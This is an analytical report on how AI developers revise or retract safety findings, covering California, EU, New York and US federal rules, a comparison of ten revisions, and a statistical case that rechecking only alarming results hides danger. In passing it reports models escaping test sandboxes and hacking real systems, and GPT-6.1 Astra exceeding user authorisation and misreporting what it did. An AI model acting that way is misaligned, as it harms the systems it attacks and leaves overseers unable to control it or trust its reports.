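Incidents can show that an earlier safety finding was too favourable. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that learns more after reporting may file an amended report but does not have to. Starting in 2027, the Office will publish only anonymous totals, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a nuclear operator's retraction alongside its original report.

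Most near misses are not reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion because nobody was hurt, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The last reason is debatable, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer and evade its controls, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. But even if the exclusion did not apply, OpenAI had grounds to conclude that it did not have to report the incident. Without injury or catastrophic harm, the law would require a report only if the models had used deception against OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

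Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

An employee may be the only person who knows that a developer checked selectively. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. They can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly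 updates.

If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This protection does not cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. The late amendments also removed contractors, so a contractor who had noticed the missing filters on Anthropic's platforms would not have qualified. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that the amendments left too few people protected.

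### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

SB 53 gives the state no express right to inspect a developer's test records. Developers must keep for five years any information they redact from required documents, but they have no general duty to keep the transcripts and scores that an outsider would need to check a retraction.

The attorney general has to rely on broader investigative powers. The California Attorney General's Office announced at the end of September that it had subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's subsequent lawsuit accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations.

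The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments. The state says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but they show that even a subpoena may not quickly produce the evidence behind a safety claim.

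The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 is known. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan thought might become the law's first test, has led to no known public ruling.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised system of AI audits, including independent verification organisations. These could provide the outside check that SB 53 does not require. Newsom also ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor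 of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards in November. None of these measures is known to require a developer to get approval before acting on a retraction.

### Contesting a classification in Europe

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting out a formal procedure for reclassifying a model. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that present "systemic risk". According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

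A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the company can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that the model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The company may ask for a reassessment, but under the European Commission's *Article 52* it must wait six months and provide new evidence. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months after that decision before asking again, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. For example, a company designated on 1 March could first ask on 1 September. If the Commission refused on 1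 November, the company could ask again on 1 May of the following year.

A developer in California can change its own determination and act on it, but a developer in the EU must first persuade the European Commission. Article 52 of the EU AI Act does not suspend the developer's duties while it waits for a decision. The Commission must keep a current public list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to see when it removes one.

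The reassessment procedure is poorly suited to claims of error, however, because a request must rest on reasons that have arisen since the designation. A company that found a marking error in its original tests would have to argue that discovering the error counts as a new reason. The right to reassessment also applies only to models the Commission has designated, so a company whose model entered the class through the computing threshold has to make its case when it notifies the Commission.

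The classification is also much broader than the findings developers usually withdraw. If OpenAI announced that Astra had never been Critical in cybersecurity, Astra would presumably still be a systemic-risk model because of the computing power used to train it.

### Updating a model report under the Code of Practice

Other European provisions cover findings about particular dangers. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate systemic-risk models with up-to-date methods, document their adversarial testing and report without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

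Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report for each systemic-risk model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, for example because their assessment was materially inaccurate. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months. Each updated report needs a change log with the date, a version number, and an explanation of how and why the report changed. An entry written like OpenAI's HealthBench correction would lack the required explanation.

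The duty to update promptly is stronger for bad news. A company that discovers its filters were off has clearly lost part of its justification. If it instead decides that a model is less dangerous than it reported, the risks remain acceptable by its own reasoning, and it could probably wait for the next regular update. That reasoning no longer holds if the company relaxes a safeguard its justification depended on. When a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the Code requires the company to finish the new risk assessment before it makes the changed model available. It may be arguable whether switching off an external filter counts as changing the model, but this requirement comes closer than any of the other rules to making a developer check a retraction before acting on it.

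The AI Office sees the full reports, while the public usually gets at most a summary. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include negligently answering a request with misleading information.

### New York and the federal testing arrangement

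The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and violations include making false statements. New York will have a shorter reporting deadline than California and higher penalties for repeat violations. It has no known procedure for approving a retraction.

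A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had nevertheless used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Officials who can stop a release have considerable power to demand evidence. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has to inform the government when it changes a finding that officials relied on.

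### Claims made to customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it does not have to prove that they meant to. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is not known to be investigating a withdrawn finding, but it could use these powers to do so.

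The FTC could more easily challenge a false retraction if the company used it to sell a product. Many consumers might rely on a launch post saying an earlier warning was mistaken, while few read technical appendices. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop the deception, and a company that breaks the order can face large fines. In privacy cases, such orders have required years of independent assessments, which could be more useful than a fine for an AI developer. States have similar laws. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a June lawsuit in which Florida accuses OpenAI of launching ChatGPT deceptively and tries to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

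Developers that sell shares to the public face further liability. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, bars a company from making a materially false statement to investors or making a statement misleading by leaving out material facts. Investors have to show intent or, in most courts, recklessness, so an honest mistake is not fraud. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter about the registration statement a company files when it offers shares. Investors can sue the company over a material falsehood in that document without proving intent, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful.

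Many safety findings are opinions, such as "we believe this model is below the threshold". The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion and a reasonable investor would have expected a sounder basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that tells investors it believes an earlier finding was mistaken, after checking only the evidence it disliked, could be accused of misleading them in the same way.

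This gives Anthropic a strong reason to be careful in its statement to prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. But securities law protects investors, not the public. If a false retraction raised profits and the danger never materialised, shareholders might have nothing to sue over. Investors also have less protection when a company says nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements.

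### The legal position in December 2026

| Regime | Must the developer report the change? | May it act at once? | Who can demand the evidence? | Cost of a false claim of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Material framework changes within 30 days; no express duty to correct a published finding | Yes, if its framework allows | The attorney general, through general investigative powers | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the claim was sincere and reasonable |
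| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories update the AI Office when their justification is materially undermined, and regularly for top models | Not to leave the systemic-risk class; after a deliberate model change, a new assessment comes first | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incidents within 72 hours; no known specific duty for retractions | No known approval step | State authorities | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
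| FTC consumer protection | No general duty | Yes | The FTC, by subpoena | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| US voluntary testing framework | Terms not public | Unclear; officials have used export controls to withdraw models | Federal officials, on unpublished terms | No published penalty |
| Securities law | Only where silence would make a statement to investors misleading, or where a filing requires disclosure | Yes | The SEC, and shareholders whose lawsuits proceed far enough | Damages and SEC penalties |

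## What the cases share: incentives and selective checking

Under most current law, a developer can act on its own retraction before anyone else has examined it, so its reasons for retracting matter. The table compares ten changes from late 2025 and 2026. A change is favourable if it made the developer or its model look better or removed an obligation, and unfavourable if it made either look worse or added an obligation.

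| Case | Kind of change | Direction | Who raised it | What the developer gained or lost | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's training data, November 2025 | Correction of a false statement | Unfavourable | Anthropic | A slightly weaker selling point | No, the training records are private |
| Promise of sabotage reports, February 2026 | New wording | Favourable | Anthropic | Fewer future models need a report | Yes, both texts are public |
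| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | New reading of a rule | Favourable | OpenAI; the Midas Project contested it | Release without a disputed safeguard | The rule, but not the model's autonomy |
| Automated-research threshold, February to July 2026 | New thresholds | Favourable | Anthropic, partly after readers' questions | No declared crossing | The wording, but not the pace of research |
| Novel-weapons threshold, May 2026 | New threshold | Favourable | Anthropic | Possibly avoided a crossing | The wording, but not the tests |
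| Staff survey on Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Miscounted answer | Unfavourable | METR | Weaker evidence of safety | Only METR, and only in part |
| February weapons rating, August 2026 | Higher risk rating | Unfavourable | Anthropic | Embarrassment, but no new obligation | No, the transcripts are private |
| GPT-6 Astra's launch scores, September 2026 | New numbers | Mixed | A Fortune reporter | A bigger lead over a rival, a smaller one over its own older model | Only through archived copies |
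| Astra's health-advice scores, September 2026 | New numbers | Unknown | OpenAI | Unknown | Not from the card, which omits the old scores |
| Mathematics manuscripts, October 2026 | Withdrawal | Unfavourable | Unknown | Three fewer results | Yes, mathematicians can read the proofs |

The first case concerned ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. Anthropic had written that it trained Opus 4.5 only on the test's public training questions, but it had trained the model on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test questions. The scores it reported came from a separate set of questions that it had not trained the model on.

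The last case shows how much easier a retraction is to judge when the evidence is public, though it does not involve a safety finding. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the preprints because they contained errors, less than 24 hours after releasing them. A mathematician can check a proof for mistakes without access to OpenAI's models or records.

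All four favourable changes altered the wording or reading of a rule or promise, and all four unfavourable ones corrected a fact. One explanation is that developers take advantage of vague rules. A more innocent one is that staff notice a rule when it hinders their work but not when it is too lax. That would still be selective checking, applied to rules instead of scores.

The Next Web writes that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the company's models may give significant uplift to the groups in question but do not meet the reworded weapons threshold. The original threshold was about uplift, so the models might have met it.

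These ten cases cannot show how often revisions are motivated. Even if they were a random sample, four out of ten being favourable would be compatible with a true share of about 12% to 74%. They are also far from random, because they come from two companies that publish more than most, several involve the same policy, and they include only changes that somebody noticed. A favourable change is not necessarily a motivated one. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many findings each developer rechecked and left alone, and developers do not publish that.

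### What a developer can gain

The most immediate gain is an earlier release. OpenAI's framework bars the company from releasing a model rated High until it has safeguards for the risk, as Fortune (2026) explained when GPT-5.3-Codex appeared. Developers now replace their models so quickly that even a short delay can noticeably reduce a model's time as the flagship. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. Delaying GPT-6 Astra by 30 days would have cut its time as OpenAI's flagship by 40% if the successor had kept to its schedule.

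Safeguards also cost money and slow research. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place, but kept some smaller runs on hold. An incident caused that pause, but a rating can have similar effects, as Astra's possible Critical rating did.

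A developer bears these costs alone if its rivals do not slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough to continue. The two companies might therefore have ended up on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public.

Investors and customers do not necessarily want to hear that a developer's model is weak, so the developer may be happy for people to think it is powerful, as long as it can avoid the obligations that follow. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI describing Astra as "state-of-the-art" in cybersecurity, among other fields. Astra's cybersecurity skill also earned it its Critical rating. The table fits this explanation, since the favourable changes narrowed obligations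 but did not change the models' scores.

Legal exposure gives a developer another reason to reinterpret a rule. After the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting a safeguard, OpenAI's best defense was to argue that the safeguard had never been required. Nolan wrote that penalties could reach millions of dollars if an investigation upheld the allegations.

Disclosing bad news can also bring criticism. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, the office of US Rep. Casar used the details against the company. It wrote in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". The criticism was fair, but it may lead a company to disclose less next time.

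### What a developer can lose

Being caught in a false or convenient retraction would damage a developer's reputation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that OpenAI's alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because California's law requires little more than that developers follow their own plans. Candour can also earn goodwill, as when Anthropic's August report somewhat improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company.

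Employees are harder to mislead than the public, because some of them know which results the company rechecked and why. They can object, report the company or leave. In September, the Florida radio station WDBO carried a story about an Anthropic researcher who had announced his resignation over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Such departures hurt a company that competes for researchers, and are especially awkward for one planning a share offering.

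Regulators and courts can also deter developers from making misleading claims. California is already suing OpenAI over claims about its monitoring and testing, and investors can sue a publicly traded developer that has misled them.

All of these deterrents depend on somebody finding out. They work best when a critic can compare a developer's new reading of a rule with the published text. They are weaker when the evidence is in private transcripts. They are weakest when the developer has sincerely corrected real errors but looked for them only in the results it disliked, because an employee might not see anything wrong with that.

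### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did accept an unfavourable finding in September 2026, confirming on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

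Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying the model would "push ahead on a task without asking the user for permission". It also sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

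The model had also become less likely to give up on a task, which was an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness". A company determined to launch could have explained these results away by saying that the model was merely more persistent, or that the tests were too strict about what counts as permission. OpenAI is not known to have tried either argument.

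The case is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to accept the finding. Pearl concluded that OpenAI had declined to ship "a faulty product". The company was also already selling GPT-6 Astra and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, which limited its losses. No known threshold determination was involved, so OpenAI did not have to choose between its framework and its release date.

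A finding that a model is too good at hacking is a harder test of a developer's honesty, because customers value the skill and the harm falls mostly on other people. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is therefore stronger evidence of its honesty, since it told Axios in August that the model might be Critical when it could have waited for firmer evidence. Together, the two decisions show that OpenAI does not discard every inconvenient result, but they do not show how it treats one with a plausible flaw.

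### How honest rechecking can hide danger

Suppose developers test 1,000 models, 500 of which are over a danger threshold, and the test is right 90% of the time. It flags 450 of the dangerous models and misses 50, and it clears 450 of the safe models and flags the other 50 by mistake.

The developers then recheck only the 500 flagged models, using a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. They withdraw a finding whenever the second test contradicts it. The second test correctly clears 45 of the 50 false alarms, but it also wrongly clears 10% of the 450 dangerous models, which is another 45.

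The developers have now made 90 retractions. Nobody lied, and every retraction rests on a real test result, but half of them are wrong. The recheck has cut false alarms from 50 to 5 and raised the number of dangerous models rated safe from 50 to 95. The total number of wrong ratings is still 100, but most of them now understate the danger.

Half the retractions are wrong because the two tests are equally accurate. When one result indicates danger and the other indicates safety, they cancel out, and the chance that the model is dangerous returns to the 50% it was before testing. The developers treat these conflicting results as proof of safety only because they ran the reassuring test second.

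Suppose the developers also recheck the 500 models that the first test cleared. The second test catches 45 of the 50 dangerous models that the first one missed, and wrongly flags 45 of the 450 safe ones. If the second result always stands, the developers are in effect using the second test alone, so they are back to clearing 50 dangerous models and flagging 50 safe ones. This removes the bias towards rating models safe, but the ratings are no more accurate than before.

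Rechecking everything helps because it reveals the 180 models on which the tests disagree, 90 of them dangerous. If a third independent test of the same quality settles those cases, only 14 dangerous models end up rated safe and 14 safe ones rated dangerous.

| Procedure | Dangerous models rated safe | Safe models rated dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 50 | 50 |
| Recheck only the flagged models | 95 | 5 |
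| Recheck only the cleared models | 5 | 95 |
| Recheck every model and keep the second result | 50 | 50 |
| Recheck every model and settle disagreements with a third test | 14 | 14 |

Real tests often share errors. Two tests may use the same leaked questions or the same lenient grader, or both may fail in the same way to draw out what a model can do. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, their results would never conflict, so there would be no retractions and the original 100 errors would remain.

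When the two tests partly overlap, the results fall in between. Suppose the second test repeats the first result half the time and is independent the other half. Rechecking only the flagged models then produces 45 retractions instead of 90, but half of those retractions are still wrong, and about 73 dangerous models end up rated safe.

Shared errors also make agreement between tests less reassuring. If the tests are independent, 410 models pass both, and 5 of those, or about 1%, are dangerous. That share rises to about 6% with the partial overlap and 10% with complete overlap. A developer that reports two clean results may therefore have little more evidence than one clean result would give.

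### How developers treat welcome and unwelcome scores

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 records doubts about results both above and below its thresholds. In one test, a model had to write a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, and the threshold was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 (about 33%), and Anthropic then declared the test "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". It also called a virology test saturated, because even an older model had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. On some computational biology tasks, it found that models could score highly by looking up or remembering answers instead of doing the analysis.

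Anthropic was sceptical of a reassuring result too. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern, but Anthropic warned that human grading made the scores unreliable. Anthropic also studied the model's failures in tests of autonomous research and improved its prompts to address them, which tends to raise scores. A developer that investigates low scores in this way and also searches high scores for leaks is not checking selectively in the crude sense.

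Anthropic was right that a saturated test cannot show a model to be safe. But if a developer drops each test as soon as a model passes it, only the tests the model fails will remain, which can make the model look less capable than it is. Anthropic supported its conclusion about Opus 4's research abilities partly by noting that the model scored well below the threshold on most evaluations. That is weaker evidence if the tests the model passed no longer count.

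METR found the clearest known example of selective checking in Anthropic's later survey about Opus 4.6, where the company followed up only on answers that implied more risk.

A welcome result may also go unchecked until something outside the company prompts a review. Anthropic at first had no unwelcome result to prompt a search of its old test transcripts for break-ins. It began searching them on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to the Casar letter.

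### When alarming results deserve more scrutiny

A developer could object that false alarms waste a lot of resources and that it makes sense to check the results with the largest consequences. Doctors similarly confirm a positive screening test before operating but send patients with negative results home.

The comparison works if few of the people tested have the disease. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 models are over the threshold. The first test flags 90 of those and 90 safe models. Rechecking these 180 models clears 81 safe ones and 9 dangerous ones, so 90% of the retractions are correct. Total errors fall from 100 to 28, even though the number of dangerous models rated safe rises from 10 to 19.

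Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The recheck removes nine false alarms for every danger it hides, so it does more good than harm unless a missed danger is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm. In the original example, where half the models were dangerous, it does more good than harm only if a false alarm is more harmful than a missed danger. That is hard to believe for the capabilities in safety frameworks, which developers chose because those capabilities could lead to mass deaths. But not every missed danger leads to a disaster, so the true ratio of the two harms is uncertain.

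Developers' newest models probably resemble the original example more than the screening clinic. A company tests a model most intensively when it expects the model to be near a threshold, as OpenAI did for months before GPT-5.3-Codex. An alarming result about such a model is unsurprising, and one contrary test should not outweigh it.

The objection is also stronger if the recheck is much better than the first test. In the original example, a second test that was right 99% of the time would clear nearly all of the 50 false alarms and only four or five dangerous models. But it would also find nearly all of the 50 dangerous models that the first test missed. Expense would be the only reason not to retest the models that passed, and the developer is poorly placed to judge whether the expense is worth it. The developer pays for the extra tests and bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while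 other people bear most of the harm from a missed danger. A developer that sincerely weighed only its own expenses and losses would recheck alarming results too often and reassuring ones too rarely.

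## Checks that can separate error from motivated revision

An outsider judging a retraction has to establish whether the fault existed, whether the developer would have acted on it if the result had been welcome, and whether the model is in fact below the threshold. The last question has to be checked separately because an honest correction can still produce a false finding.

### Strong and weak evidence

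Evidence is good at separating error from motivated revision if a developer revising for convenience would find it hard to supply. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer would have made the same correction to a welcome result. The developer's staff then explain, with obvious sincerity, that they made a mistake. If 95% of developers who would have corrected a welcome result would offer such an explanation, and 90% of those who would not have corrected it would too, the reader's estimate should rise only to 51%.

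Suppose we initially put the chance that a developer was even-handed at 50%, and it then shows that it applied the same correction to its favourable results. If 60% of even-handed developers could show this but only 10% of the others could, our estimate should rise to 86%. These percentages are invented. The sincerity of the developer's staff is weak evidence, because staff who check selectively usually believe in what they are doing.

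| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that anyone can reproduce | The original finding contained an error | The developer may have looked for faults only there |
| A rule for invalid tests, written before the results | The developer would have discarded a welcome result too | The rule may be vague, or the developer may have ignored it before |
| The same correction applied to favourable results | The developer did not check selectively | The developer may choose which results to include |
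| A rerun by an external reviewer | Whether the model is below the threshold | Both tests may share a flaw |
| Sincere staff | Nobody is lying | Selective checking does not require a lie |
| A plausible story | An error could have happened | Most tests have some flaw that could explain a high score |
| Good timing | Very little | The developer chooses when to announce |

A rule for discarding invalid tests should be specific enough to bind the developer. It might require staff to discard a test if biologists disagree with the automated grader on more than 10% of a random sample of answers. The developer would have to draw that sample after every test, whatever the score. Anthropic called a test of Claude Opus 4 saturated after the model had passed it. Such a rule would have shown whether the company would have dropped the test regardless of the result.

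Timing is a poor guide to whether a retraction is honest. Developers do most of their testing shortly before launches, so they also find many honest mistakes then. A company with other motives can wait to retract a finding until a quiet month, when the retraction will look less suspicious.

### A sign error and a secret test

In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts that all failed because of a single sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. They were among 722 it had published the day before, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn manuscript. It also revised 14 others, for instance by repairing proofs and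 stating assumptions more clearly. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

Mathematicians can follow the argument to the faulty line themselves. They can also look for faults in the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI did not withdraw, in case OpenAI checked selectively.

Public evidence is of little use unless mathematicians are willing to examine it, and checking hundreds of proofs takes a great deal of expert time. A group of professional mathematicians criticised the mass release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and urged colleagues to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

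A developer cannot be as open about a test of biological weapons skills. Publishing the questions might help people who want to build such weapons, and the questions might end up in the next model's training data. The developer can announce that its grader wrongly accepted 18 answers, but the public cannot read those answers and has to rely on someone who has.

### What the original report should contain

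Someone checking a retraction can compare it only with what the developer recorded at the time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how system cards should report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and includes a three-page template.

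Several items on their checklist would make a later claim of error easier to test. A developer should disclose:

- what results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability;
- how many questions the test has, how staff wrote the marking criteria, and whether they compared an automated grader with human ones;
- the exact model version, which safeguards were active, and how many times the developer ran the test;
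- what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered those conditions in advance;
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

The most important check is whether the developer said in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong. If it wrote in March that it would drop a High rating if independent markers put the score below a certain number, anyone can see in June whether the score fell below that number. Without such a statement, the developer can choose the threshold after seeing the new score.

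The standard also asks for details that developers often leave out. For o3, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot follow such a change unless the developer documents it. Marking open-ended answers takes more judgement than marking multiple-choice ones, which leaves more room for a later claim that the marking was wrong.

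The standard covers only how well a test is reported, so a developer could meet it with a well-documented bad test. Its checklist also has no item for later corrections. A developer could fill that gap by publishing the old and new results together, explaining what prompted the recheck, and listing the other results it rechecked in the same way.

When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and including that party's statement in the report. A retraction could include a similar statement, such as "We read all 200 answers and agree with the new marks," which would be much stronger evidence than the developer's assurance.

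### Working through a disputed biology score

Suppose a developer gives a model 200 secret questions about failed laboratory procedures. It has already set the threshold for a High biology rating at 120 correct answers. An automated grader marks 130 correct, so in March the developer rates the model High, filters its answers and verifies the identity of some users. In June the developer announces that the grader had accepted vague answers. Its own biologists have corrected the score to 112, and it wants to remove the High rating.

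An external reviewer should start by requesting these records:

- all 200 questions and answers, with both sets of marks, including the answers whose marks did not change;
- every version of the grader's instructions, with dates;
- messages showing who first suspected the grader, why, and what else they checked;
- the results of every other model, and of any human experts, that the same grader marked;
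- the March report behind the rating, including the other tests and any dissent;
- the exact model the developer tested, in working order.

According to the records, the developer's biologists re-marked only the 130 answers the grader had accepted. They rejected 18 of these, leaving 112. Nobody rechecked the 70 answers the grader had rejected.

The reviewer then has outside biologists mark all 200 answers without seeing any earlier marks. They agree with the developer about the 18 but also find 12 good answers among the 70 rejected ones. The correct score is 124, which is over the line, so the retraction is wrong even though the developer found a real fault.

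Suppose instead that the outside biologists find only 2 good answers among the 70, which makes the score 114. The reviewer should then ask why the developer set the threshold at 120. If it did so because human experts averaged 120 with the same grader, the grader may have been too generous to the experts as well. If their correct average were 108, the model would still have beaten them, and the developer would have corrected only the model's score.

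If people marked the experts' answers properly, the line stays at 120 and the model's score of 114 is 6 answers below it. Treating the questions as a random sample of those the developer could have asked gives a 95% confidence interval of about 100 to 128 correct answers. That range includes 120, so the score is weak evidence that the model is below the line. A developer that rated the model High because it could not rule out the danger still cannot rule it out.

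A rerun can provide better evidence. The reviewer should use new questions of similar difficulty and the model version from March, with refusals turned off and the best available tools. Markers should not know which model wrote which answer. Also testing an older model clearly below the threshold and a newer one clearly above it would show whether the new questions are too hard or too easy. The reviewer should also read the transcripts for signs that the model did badly on purpose.

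Before the rerun, the reviewer and the developer should agree in writing on what result would justify lifting the rating. They might require the whole confidence interval to be below the line, which on a 200-question test means 106 or fewer correct answers. A model that really gets 57% of such questions right would need a test of more than 1,000 questions to meet that standard. At that point, a study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help may make more sense.

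| What the reviewer finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| Outside markers confirm the 18 errors and find few good answers among the 70 | The new score is right, but it may be too close to the line to settle the rating |
| The 70 include 12 good answers | The claim fails, because the true score is 124 |
| The experts' scores fall as much as the model's | The claim fails, because the line has to fall too |
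| The rerun's whole interval is below the line | Strong support for lifting the rating, if no other test points to High |
| The rerun's interval includes the line | The rating stays as a precaution |
| The March decision rested mainly on other tests | The developer corrects the score but keeps the rating |
| The developer has lost the original answers | Nobody can confirm the claim of a grading fault, and only a rerun could justify lifting the rating |
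| The same grader cleared another model, and nobody rechecked it | The reviewer should have those answers marked again as well |

The developer does not have to wait for all of this before correcting the number. It can publish the disputed score immediately, as long as it labels the score as disputed and leaves the safeguards on.

### Keeping the safeguards during a review

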